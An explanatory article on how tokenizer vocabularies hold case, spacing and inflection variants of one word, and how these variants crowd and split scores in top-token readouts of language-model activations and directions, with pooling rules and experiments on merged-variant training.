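# Case, spacing and inflection variants of one word in top-token readouts of language models

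## Why a vocabulary holds several entries for one word, and how a top-token list is made

Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes text. Most are short strings: a common word together with the space before it, a fragment of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. The complete set is the model's vocabulary, and it holds separate entries for strings that a person would call the same word, such as " river", "river" and "River". Internally the model computes with vectors, long lists of numbers, and researchers often want to find out what a given vector, or direction, stands for. A cheap method is to score every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the direction promotes it, and to print the highest scorers. An invented top-token list of this kind might run:

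" river", "river", " River", " rivers", " lake", "River", " stream", " bank"

Five of the eight entries are variants of the word "river". Four are spelling variants, which differ only in leading space or capitalization. The fifth, " rivers", is an inflection variant, another grammatical form of the same lemma (the form under which a dictionary lists the word). Someone labeling the direction would want to know whether it stands for the word "river", for bodies of water, or perhaps, given the capitals, for the names of rivers. They would also want to know whether the five entries are evidence of anything or appear only because the vocabulary contains five forms of the word. A label is faithful if it correctly predicts what activates the direction or what the direction makes the model do. Whether merging the five entries into one "river" makes the label more faithful depends on where the entries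 come from and how their scores arise.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most developers build a vocabulary with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text, because translation systems with a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words could not produce a word outside the list. The algorithm starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a corpus, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Frequent words end up as one symbol, while rare words remain in pieces. The size of the final vocabulary is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, which is the algorithm's only setting.

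Few words had variants in this first version. Sennrich and colleagues first separated words from punctuation and "truecased" the text, which removes capitals that words have only because they start a sentence. They marked the end of each word with a special symbol and ignored what came before the word.

The variants appeared when developers stopped lowercasing text and discarding its spacing. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted the model to be able to assign a probability to any string, so they had to preserve case and spacing. They ran the algorithm on bytes, of which there are only 256. Without restrictions, it created separate entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They therefore forbade merges between different categories of character, such as letters and punctuation, but made an exception for the space, because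 joining a space to a neighbouring word compresses text much better. They expected the exception to add "only minimal fragmentation of words across multiple vocab tokens".

In practice, a search pattern cuts the text into chunks before any counting starts, and merges happen only inside a chunk. A chunk of letters may begin with one space. The blog tutorial *Understanding Byte Pair Encoding* runs the GPT-2 pattern on "my dog. your dog." and gets "my", " dog", ".", " your", " dog", ".". Under this leading-space convention, the space belongs to the word after it. A word with nothing before it has no leading space, so the GPT-2 tokenizer encodes a word differently at the start of a sentence, as the documentation in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2* notes.

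The sentence "The hen saw the cat (the grey one)." contains three forms of "the". The pattern splits off "The" at the start, " the" after the verb, and "the" after the bracket, where the space is grouped with the bracket instead. Suppose a tiny corpus contains only these three chunks, with " the" occurring six times, "The" three times and "the" twice. With ␣ standing for the space, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

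| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | " the" (6 times) | "The" (3 times) | "the" (2 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | ␣ t h e | T h e | t h e |
| 1 | h + e | 11 | ␣ t he | T he | t he |
| 2 | t + he | 8 | ␣ the | T he | the |
| 3 | ␣ + the | 6 | ␣the | T he | the |
| 4 | T + he | 3 | ␣the | The | the |

The five characters and four merges give nine entries, three of which are forms of the same English word. If the developer had stopped after three merges, "The" would still be two tokens, "T" and "he", while both lowercase forms would be single tokens.

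The tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, so the model never receives the letters. The number is used only to find a row of trainable parameters in a table. The tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which a vocabulary of 65 tokens has a table of 65 rows. If "the", "␣the" and "The" are numbers 6, 7 and 8, nothing in those numbers marks them as one word. Any similarity between their rows comes from training, because the forms appear in similar contexts. Land and Meister (2026) point out that training adjusts a form's row when that particular form appears in the text. An unusual spelling of an everyday word may therefore get no more training than a genuinely rare string.

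Capitalization separates the forms further, since uppercase and lowercase letters are different characters and take part in different merges. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) compares tokenizers and lists "running" and "Running" as single tokens in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Of these, only Gemma 2 has "RUNNING" as a single token. Llama 3 splits it into "RUN" and "NING", and Mistral splits it into "R", "UN" and "NING". The forms of a longer word may have no tokens in common. Llama 3 splits "unbelievably" into "un", "belie" and "vably", and "UNBELIEVABLY" into "UN", "BEL", "IE", "V", "AB" and "LY".

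The algorithm does not use grammatical rules, so an inflected form such as " rivers" gets its own entry if it is frequent enough, just as " river" does.

### How many variants existing vocabularies hold

In *The Languini Kitchen*, Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023) built a vocabulary of 32,768 entries from English books. When they lowercased every entry and removed spaces and punctuation, 8,160 entries (24.9%) were duplicates. The vocabulary had six entries for "chapter": lowercase, initial capital and all capitals, each with and without a space before it. It had three for "house": "house", " house" and " House".

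Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, made a similar count that included plurals for the vocabularies of well-known models. Their near-duplicate rate is the share of entries that would disappear if each group of duplicates were merged into one.

| Vocabulary | Entries | Space | Case | Plural | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
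| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100,000 | 19% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| Claude 2.1 | 65,000 | 25% | 23% | 9% | 46% |
| Llama 1 and 2 | 32,000 | 17% | 31% | 22% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B and Mixtral | 32,000 | 15% | 32% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 21% | 20% | 7% | 39% |

The separate columns add up to more than the last one because an entry can duplicate another in two ways at once. If a variant has to be an entry for the same word, the figures also overstate how many variants there are. The plural rule drops a final "s" from any entry of four letters or more, which turns "news" into "new". Space pairs are a larger problem, because an entry without a leading space is often not a word at all. Schäfer and colleagues drew 100 of these pairs at random and looked up where each member first occurred in the training text. In 53 pairs the two members meant much the same, as with " writing" and the "writing"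 in "handwriting". About half of the remaining pairs clearly differed. For example, " he" is a pronoun, while "he" without a space can be the middle of "breathe". The other pairs contained fragments too short to have a recognizable meaning.

A count that starts from a list of words avoids this difficulty, at least in part. Land and Meister, who propose a vocabulary without such duplicates, looked up the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It stores 3,784 of them whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each. About one in five of those 3,784 words (771) appear in all six forms. At that average, the 3,784 words fill about 15,900 entries, or about 16% of the vocabulary. A University of New Mexico teaching page on tokens gives the size of cl100k as 100,277 entries.

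Land and Meister also found 5,178 words that are a single token with a leading space but split without one, or the reverse. The split form has two pieces in 89% of these cases and more in the rest. For instance, " together" with its leading space can be one entry, while "together" without the space splits into "to" and "gether". Such a word has fewer whole entries that can appear in a top-token list. If anything appears in place of the missing form, it is a fragment like "to", which a reader will probably not connect with the word.

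The mix of variants depends on the language. Land and Meister trained vocabularies of 34,685 entries each on web text in six languages, using byte-pair encoding and the usual leading-space convention. They then measured the share of entries that differ from another entry only by a space or only by capitalization.

| Language | Differ by space | Differ by case |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.3% | 37.4% |
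| German | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| Finnish | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| Russian | 19.3% | 17.4% |
| Arabic | 20.4% | 2.1% |
| Korean | 38.8% | 3.5% |

The two columns can't be added together because they overlap: "the" may have both " the" and "The" as partners. They also aren't comparable with the rates of Schäfer and colleagues. In a vocabulary of ten entries with one duplicate pair, Land and Meister would count both members and report 20%, whereas the rate of removable entries would be 10%. Arabic and Korean script have no capital letters, so the few case duplicates there presumably come from Latin-script words on Arabic and Korean web pages. Most spelling variants in a top-token list from a Korean vocabulary will therefore differ in spacing, while an English list will contain both spacing and case variants.

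*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces the newer vocabularies of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 back to cl100k, and finds that GPT-4o's vocabulary of 200,000 entries largely includes the entries of most others. That comparison normalized the markers tokenizers use for a leading space, so it is only rough evidence that the variants survived too. Still, these counts are hard to reconcile with the "minimal fragmentation" that Radford and colleagues expected.

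### From an internal state to a list of tokens

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer, each layer adding something to it. The vector at a given position after layer ℓ is an internal state, written hₗ. In the largest GPT-2 it has 1,600 components. After the last layer the model normalizes the state, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W. This matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's unembedding row uₜ with the normalized final state is the token's logit, its raw score:

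zₜ = uₜ · norm(h_final)

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one over the vocabulary:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

The top-k list contains the k tokens with the highest logits, in descending order. The softmax preserves this order, so sorting by probability gives the same list. The readout mass of a token is its probability, and the readout mass of a group of tokens is the sum of their probabilities.

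Each variant has its own row in the unembedding matrix, so each gets its own logit. The rows must differ for the model to predict well, because the next token should be " the" after "saw" but "the" after an opening bracket. But to the extent that training has made the rows similar, a state that gives one variant a high logit will usually give the others high logits too. The word then appears several times in the list, and the softmax splits its probability among the variants.

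Nothing restricts the calculation to the last layer. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied it to the intermediate states of GPT-2, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and called the method the logit lens:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(hₗ))

The results made sense surprisingly early in the network. For the text "GPT-3, an autoregressive", the top guesses for the last word in intermediate layers included "enormous" and "massive". The guesses usually moved from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, then towards the final prediction. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that each layer only adds to the state, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. When their meaning changes, the lens gives misleading results. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this reliance on a shared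 coordinate system as the method's main weakness. Nostalgebraist also cautioned that a state may hold information that no list of tokens shows.

The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, corrects for the change of coordinates. It rests on a question about small changes: if one nudges the state at layer ℓ and position t, how does the final state move, at that position and at every later position t′? To a first approximation the answer is a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian. One such matrix reflects a single context, so the method averages over positions and over a thousand prompts resembling the training text:

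Jₗ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

The result is a single square matrix per layer, which replaces all the layers that follow:

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗ hₗ))

If Jₗ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a high score means that the state makes the model more likely to produce the token, either next or later in the text. The lists remain mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, they can include words for concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, "halfway" and "done" rose in the ranking while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five.

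The Jacobian lens changes the map applied before the unembedding, but not the unembedding itself. At each layer it has one vector per token, the rows of WJₗ, so every variant in the vocabulary has its own vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists as a limitation of the basic lens that it finds only concepts that have a single-token name. If a word is a single token in some forms and split into several in others, this limitation affects only the split forms.

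### Reading an activation and reading a fixed direction

Researchers use the same projection on two quite different objects. One is an activation, the state that a particular text produces at a particular layer and position. The other is a direction that belongs to the model or to a tool attached to it and stays the same whatever the text. Examples are the output weights of a neuron, which the neuron adds to the state in proportion to how active it is, or a steering vector, which experimenters add to the state in order to change the model's behaviour. A third is a dictionary feature. To obtain these, researchers train an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each state as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. For a feature with direction f, Zhang and colleagues give the logit contributions as the plain product of f with the unembedding matrix, without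 normalization or softmax. (They leave out the normalization in their formula for the logit lens as well.)

An activation has a definite size, and its softmax probabilities are the ones the model would output if it stopped there or, under the Jacobian lens, if the averaged map replaced the remaining layers. A fixed direction has no size of its own, because its effect grows with the activity of the neuron or feature. Multiplying the direction by a positive number keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the readout mass. Suppose a direction gives " river" a score of 2 and "river" a score of 1. After a softmax, " river" has e¹, or about 2.7, times the probability of "river". If the direction is doubled, the gap between the two logits grows from 1 to 2, and the ratio becomes e², or about 7.4. Passing the direction through the final normalization settles the scale, but only by treating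 a single component as though it were the whole state. For a fixed direction, then, only the order of the tokens is safe to report without further explanation, because logit differences and shares of probability depend on a scale the researcher has chosen.

Published labels already merge variants, usually without comment. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an example in which a dictionary feature gives high logits to "Food" and "food", and the label is a "food" concept. Other directions promote different words with related meanings, such as the neuron with "press", "news" and "media" among its top tokens. The list alone does not establish that the capital in "Food" can be ignored. A feature for food in any spelling would produce these two entries, but so could one that is active mainly in headings and menus, where the capital is part of the pattern. Telling them apart requires looking at the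 texts that activate the feature, or strengthening it and observing what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues therefore class vocabulary projection as correlational evidence, which can suggest a label but is too weak to confirm it.

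## A worked list: how the variants of one word take up places and divide its score

This example readout has seven high-scoring tokens, and its numbers are invented. Six of the tokens are variants of "river". The seventh is " Danube", which has no other variants in this vocabulary. All other tokens score too low to matter.

| Token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
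| " Danube" | 5.2 | 181.3 | 28.0% |
| " river" | 5.0 | 148.4 | 23.0% |
| "river" | 4.4 | 81.5 | 12.6% |
| " River" | 4.3 | 73.7 | 11.4% |
| " rivers" | 4.2 | 66.7 | 10.3% |
| "River" | 4.0 | 54.6 | 8.4% |
| "rivers" | 3.7 | 40.4 | 6.3% |

" Danube" tops the list, so someone who labels by the top token would write "Danube". But a model that drew its next token from these probabilities would produce some form of "river" 72% of the time, about 2.6 times as often as " Danube". The choice of label can therefore change depending on whether the variants are counted separately or together. The probabilities alone don't show which label is more faithful, because a direction for the Danube would probably promote "river" as well. One would have to check whether texts about the Amazon also activate it.

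### Lost places and divided scores

Variants cause two separate problems. They take up places in the list, and they divide the word's score.

The top five tokens in the example contain only two words, because "river" fills four of the places. This affects short lists most. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which compares ways of finding steering vectors, prints three tokens per vector. For one vector meant to express surprise, it gives "MENAFN", "tears" and "Tears", so one word has two of the three places. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives "solve" and "solving" as the representative tokens of a vector about three quarters of the way through a model. It also merges variants by hand when it refers to "simplify-family tokens".

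One can easily recover the places lost to duplicate variants by keeping only the highest-ranking variant of each word and continuing down the list until it has the intended number of different words. This method uses only the order of the tokens, so it works for both activations and fixed directions.

Removing the duplicates doesn't fix the divided score. " Danube" still ranks first with 28% and " river" second with 23%. Fixing it requires combining the scores of the six variants into one score for the word, and the result depends on the pooling rule.

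### What each pooling rule favours

The sum rule adds the variants' probabilities. On the logit scale, this means adding the exponentials and taking the logarithm of the total:

sum score = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The maximum rule takes the highest of the n logits, and the mean rule takes their average. The last column of the table below gives the results if the vocabulary also contains " RIVER", with a logit of only 1.0.

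| Pooling rule | "river" | "Danube" | First | "river" with " RIVER" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6.14 | 5.20 | river | 6.15 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.20 | Danube | 5.00 |
| Mean | 4.27 | 5.20 | Danube | 3.80 |
| Sum minus ln n | 4.35 | 5.20 | Danube | 4.20 |

For an activation, the variants' probabilities add up to the probability that the next token is a form of "river", because the next token can be only one of them. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) adds probabilities this way for chosen words, with four spellings of each.

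As a measure of how strongly a direction concerns a word, however, the sum has a bias. If n variants all have the logit z, the sum score is

ln(n · exp(z)) = z + ln n

Two equal variants therefore gain 0.69 over a single entry, and six gain 1.79. A word with six entries at 4.0 would outscore a name with one entry at 5.7, even though the direction promotes the name far more than any form of the word. The number n depends on the tokenizer, not the direction. It also varies between models, and *Attention is Case-Sensitive* notes that they use different numbers of tokens for the same words. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) found that even within one vocabulary, some words are a single token in one form and several tokens in another. Common words tend to have the most entries, so summing biases labels towards them.

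Taking the maximum avoids most of this bias. *RAMP* (2026), a study of how to read answers from models that handle images and text, scores "yes" and "no" by the highest logit among each word's single-token forms. If both words have the same number of forms, the ln n terms cancel and the choice of rule matters less. A word with many variants still has a small advantage under the maximum, because random error has more chances to raise one of its logits. If every logit contained an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of six variants with the same true logit would exceed that value by about 0.63 on average.

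The mean has the opposite fault, because a weak variant that barely affects the sum pulls the mean down, as " RIVER" does in the table. A direction that promotes only lowercase words would score lower for every capitalized variant in the vocabulary.

One can also keep the sum and subtract ln n, which gives "river" a score of 6.14 − 1.79 = 4.35, the logarithm of the average exponential. This correction removes the gain exactly when all variants have equal logits. It assumes that a model without any relevant information would give every entry the same probability, so six entries together should receive six times as much as one. But real text contains " river" far more often than "rivers" without a space or " RIVER", and a rare form should raise the word's expected probability much less than a common one. Because the correction treats all forms equally, adding " RIVER" lowers the corrected score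 by 0.15 even though the other six logits stay the same. A better correction would compare the word's probability in this readout with its usual probability.

### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed a correction of that kind for testing language models on multiple-choice questions. It points out that a model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different strings for the same answer compete, even if they differ "by capitalization alone". One of its questions asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, leaving little for "Whirlpool bath". Scoring each option by its own string therefore favours answers with few paraphrases,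 but summing over variants introduces a bias towards words with many entries.

Holtzman and colleagues divided the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:".

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | neutral prompt)

Subtracting ln n is a special case of this. If the neutral prompt gave the same probability to each of the V entries in the vocabulary, a word with n entries would have a baseline of n/V. Dividing by this baseline and taking logarithms subtracts ln n and adds ln V, which is the same for all words.

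They tried the method on 16 test sets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model's size. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA rose from 33.2% with plain probabilities to 58.0% with the method. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a text continues, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. In one of their examples of the competition, two reasons for a bar closing, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM", had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, so the first was roughly 55 times as probable even though the two mean nearly the same thing. When they reversed the order and scored the bar's closing after each reason, both scores were about −12, because the string being scored was now the same.

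Higher accuracy doesn't prove that competition was the cause of the errors. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore defined the amount of competition directly. For each option they took the set of all strings with the same meaning, and counted the probability on every string in the set except the option itself. Nobody can usually list such a set in full, but the total over all options can't exceed the probability that lies outside the options. This gives a simple test. Competition cannot have changed the model's answer if

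probability outside the options < P(first option) − P(second option)

If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if synonyms of "puddle" held all of it, the "puddle" option would total only 0.45.

The same test works for a top-token list, with the two highest tokens as the options. In the river example, " Danube" leads " river" by 5 percentage points and other tokens have 49%, so merging could change the order, and under the sum rule it does. If " Danube" had 60% and " river" 15%, the remaining 25% could bring "river" to 40% at most. We could then tell, without looking for variants, that merging them would not let any other word displace " Danube".

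Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions and found evidence against competition being the main source of error. Listing the options in the prompt moved most of the probability onto them. For instruction-tuned models that also saw two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers. Yet accuracy did not always improve, and two models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, did best with the prompts that put the least probability on the options. Dividing by the baseline improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally lowered it for the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also noted that this method gives an artificially low score to an option that is the answer to many questions. A baseline correction for top-token lists would probably mark down "river" in the same way, because many states promote it.

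Later authors use the term for different cases. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes it as probability spread over spellings of "Paris" and tries to limit it by formatting the prompt consistently. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) invents an example in which a model asked "Who barks?" gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. "Cat" wins although the two dog answers total 0.6. A program can match the spellings of "Paris" by comparing strings, but it cannot match "dog" with "puppy" that way. Spelling variants are therefore the easy part of the problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that two phrasings of one answer can still receive different scores in current tests.

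### The scale of a fixed direction

All of these methods start from probabilities, which for a fixed direction depend on the chosen scale. If the seven logits came from projecting a steering vector without normalization, rescaling the vector would change the combined probability of the river forms relative to that of " Danube".

| Factor applied to all logits | Mass of "river" divided by mass of "Danube" |
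|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 |

When the scaling factor is close to zero, every exponential is close to 1, so the sum approximately counts entries. As the factor grows large, the exponential of the highest logit exceeds all the others combined, and the sum ranks the words as the maximum would. The scale chosen for a fixed direction therefore determines where the sum falls between counting entries and taking the maximum. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same large-factor limit for a simplified model, in which the change in probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest log-odds as steering strength grows.

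Published readouts vary widely on this scale. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in a range of scenarios, and found that the training had in effect added a single vector to the model's states. They scaled this vector to length 1 and projected it to token logits. The ten highest were all 0.07 or 0.08, for tokens such as "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions". After a softmax, two entries with a logit of 0 would together have 1.85 times the probability of the top token. Pooling by sum would therefore rank words almost entirely by how many vocabulary entries they have.

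In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report logits of about 22 to 36 for refusal-related vectors in Gemma 2 2B, several hundred times higher. They interpret only the ranking, which the scale does not affect.

Other researchers also avoid probabilities. *SV-Detect* (2026) passes each steering vector through the final normalization and reports raw logits, because the aim is to compare tokens, not to predict the next one. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) ranks tokens by cosine similarity, the dot product of the steering vector and a token's unembedding row divided by the lengths of both. Neither length then affects the score, and because row lengths vary between tokens, the order can differ from the order of the logits.

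Variants' raw logits can be combined by taking their maximum or mean, but adding them is a mistake. The six river logits add up to 25.6, against 5.2 for " Danube". Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, but the totals become −10.4 and −0.8, which puts " Danube" ahead.

### Merging entries, and merging too much

Any pooling rule first requires knowing which tokens belong to the same word. A simple program can strip the leading space, lowercase the letters, and replace each form with its lemma. This reduces the six river entries to one, but each step can also merge unrelated strings.

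| Step | River entries left | Examples of false merges |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the leading space | 3 | " he" (the pronoun) and "he" (a piece of "breathe") |
| Change capitals to lowercase | 2 | "Polish" and "polish", "US" and "us", "May" and "may" |
| Replace with the lemma | 1 | "leaves" (of a tree) and "leave", "saw" (the tool) and "see" |

False merges do the most harm when one of the words is common. If a direction for the United States promotes " US", lowercasing merges it with the pronoun "us", and a reader who sees only the merged list has no reason to think of a country. Finding lemmas is also difficult because programs normally use the surrounding sentence to decide whether "saw" is a verb or a noun, and a token in a list has none. The program has to guess or use the most frequent reading for every direction. Printing the original tokens next to the merged word at least lets the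 reader notice a wrong guess.

Published lists show how many places merging variants could free. Cheng and colleagues studied steering vectors that make a model refuse requests. They calculated what such a vector contributes through individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and printed the top 20 tokens for each without filtering. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, split the unembedding matrix into its main directions and printed the top 15 tokens for each. Four of these lists, recounted by hand, have the following numbers of distinct entries:

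| List | Tokens | After merging space and case | After merging lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, all heads added together | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, head 1 in layer 16 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, head 9 in layer 12 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Miyashita, Gemma 2 2B, direction 14 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

In the Qwen list, variants of "illegal" that differ in spacing and capitalization rank first, sixth, eighth and fourteenth. Merging them would free three places for other words but would hardly change the label, since "illegal" already ranks first and the list also includes "unlawful", "prohibited" and "forbidden".

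Inflection takes up more places in the Gemma list from Cheng and colleagues. The list has four forms of the verb "prohibit", two of "forbid", two spellings of "prohibition" and three of "prevention". Lemmatizing merges the four verb forms but leaves "prohibition" separate, because dictionaries list the noun on its own. One of the two spellings of "prohibition" is capitalized, and "Prohibition" is also the name of the American ban on alcohol. That reading is unlikely here because the list also contains "forbid" and "prevention", but in a list with "whiskey" and "1920s", lowercasing would remove a useful clue.

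Miyashita describes direction 14 as a set of adverbs that express a writer's stance, such as "obviously" and "inevitably". "Ironically" appears twice, with and without a space, capitalized both times. Merging the two into one entry, "ironically", would hide the fact that the lowercase forms are missing from the top 15, and that the direction might be related to sentence openings.

The Llama list is the hardest to merge correctly. Four of its 20 tokens are spellings of "reading", two of them capitalized, and the other 16 include "warning", "alarming" and "distress". "Reading" could be the noun, a form of the verb "read", the first word of a heading or the English town, and it is hard to tell which from the other tokens.

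## Models trained with the variants merged

Schäfer and colleagues, who counted the near-duplicates in well-known vocabularies, also tested whether variants such as "Reading" and " reading" are interchangeable for a language model. They merged the variants in a training text, trained models on the result, and measured how well those models predicted new text. If the variants were interchangeable, merging them should help, because the model would learn one word from all of its occurrences instead of learning each form only from its own.

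The models were GPT-2-style transformers with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. Each was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books, tokenized with a byte-pair vocabulary of 16,000 entries.

### The map S and projected perplexity

A map called S merges the variants of a word into one canonical symbol and leaves all other tokens unchanged. If S ignores spaces, capitals and plurals, " Books" becomes "book". Schäfer and colleagues applied S after tokenizing the text, so the number of tokens stays the same. For example, "The", " rivers", " are", " wide" becomes "the", "river", "are", "wide".

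They measured prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. It would be unfair to compare the plain perplexities of an ordinary model and a merged one, since the merged model has to predict only "river", while the ordinary model must also get the form right. The comparison therefore credits the ordinary model with the probability of every form of the word:

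p_S(c | context) = sum of p(w | context) over all tokens w with S(w) = c

This is the sum rule for pooling, applied to the model's final output. Suppose the ordinary model gives " river" a probability of 0.30, " rivers" 0.15 and "River" 0.05, and the next token is " river". The loss for this token is −ln 0.30 = 1.20 in plain perplexity. In the projected version it is −ln(0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.69, the same as for a merged model that gave "river" 0.50. Projected perplexity is the exponential of the average projected loss.

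One difference between the models remains: the ordinary model can see which forms came earlier in the text. Schäfer and colleagues prove that

H_S(W) = H(C) − I(earlier forms; next word | earlier words)

Here H(C) is the lowest loss any model could reach on merged text, and H_S(W) is the lowest loss it could reach if it read the original text and predicted the same merged words. The last term is a mutual information. It measures how much the forms of the earlier tokens reveal about the next word once the words themselves are known. After " rivers" the verb is likely to be "are", and after " river" it is likely to be "is". A merged model is given "river" in both cases. If the two verbs were equally common there and the form determined which one came next, merging would raise the lowest possible loss at that position by ln 2 = 0.69. If forms never revealed anything, the term would be zero,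 and a perfect model would do equally well on either text.

Applying S after tokenization also avoids the problem of comparing losses across tokenizers. Loss per token is unfair when tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers often divide the loss by the number of bytes instead. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte isn't neutral either. Among models that had learned nothing, it favoured a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries on English web text. With S, both models process the same number of tokens and bytes, so dividing by either gives the same ranking.

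Projected perplexity still fails their test, which requires all untrained models to tie. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 16,000 entries gives a word with four forms a total probability of 1/4,000. If merging removes 29% of the entries, an untrained merged model gives every word about 1/11,400. The ordinary model therefore starts ahead on words with many forms and behind on words with one. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can meet this requirement, give only the true distribution the best score, and give identical predictions identical scores. Training presumably removes most of the initial gap, but the gap is still a reason not to read much into very small differences in projected perplexity.

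### Artificial copies

Schäfer and colleagues began with variants that are interchangeable by construction. They gave every entry in the vocabulary a twin, doubling it to 32,000 entries. For each token in the training text, they chose between the twins at random with equal odds. The choice carries no information, so any loss in performance must come from the model's failure to treat the twins alike. They also tested a larger model with 370 million parameters, trained on 2.8 billion tokens.

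| Training text | Projected perplexity, small model | Projected perplexity, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.9 | 16.3 |
| Original, 85% of the data | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Original, 50% of the data | 25.3 | not reported |
| Every entry duplicated | 22.7 | 16.7 |

A model with twins does about as well as a model without them trained on 85% of the data. It therefore needs about 17% more data to match a model without twins, and this ratio stayed roughly constant up to three times the standard amount of text. Most of what the model learned about one twin evidently carried over to the other. Each twin appears only half as often as the original entry did, so a model that learned each twin only from its own occurrences might be expected to get a result close to the 25.3 of the model with half the data.

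The harm from duplication rose roughly in line with the share of the vocabulary that had twins. When 70% of the entries had one, 41% of the enlarged vocabulary was redundant, which is about the share of near-duplicates in the vocabularies of several commercial models. At that level, duplication hurt the model as much as losing about 10% of its training data. Schäfer and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what better handling of real variants could gain.

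The input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when the model reads them, show how the transfer happens. Twins started with unrelated random vectors, but after training their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, and it was higher for frequent tokens. Word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors, made the twins' vectors even more similar on the same data. The similarity therefore comes from shared contexts and doesn't depend on anything special to transformers.

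Skills learned with one twin also carried over to the other. Schäfer and colleagues froze the embeddings and fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, using only one twin of each pair. Average accuracy was 0.71 both on that twin and on the other, which was absent from the fine-tuning data. The model without twins reached 0.72.

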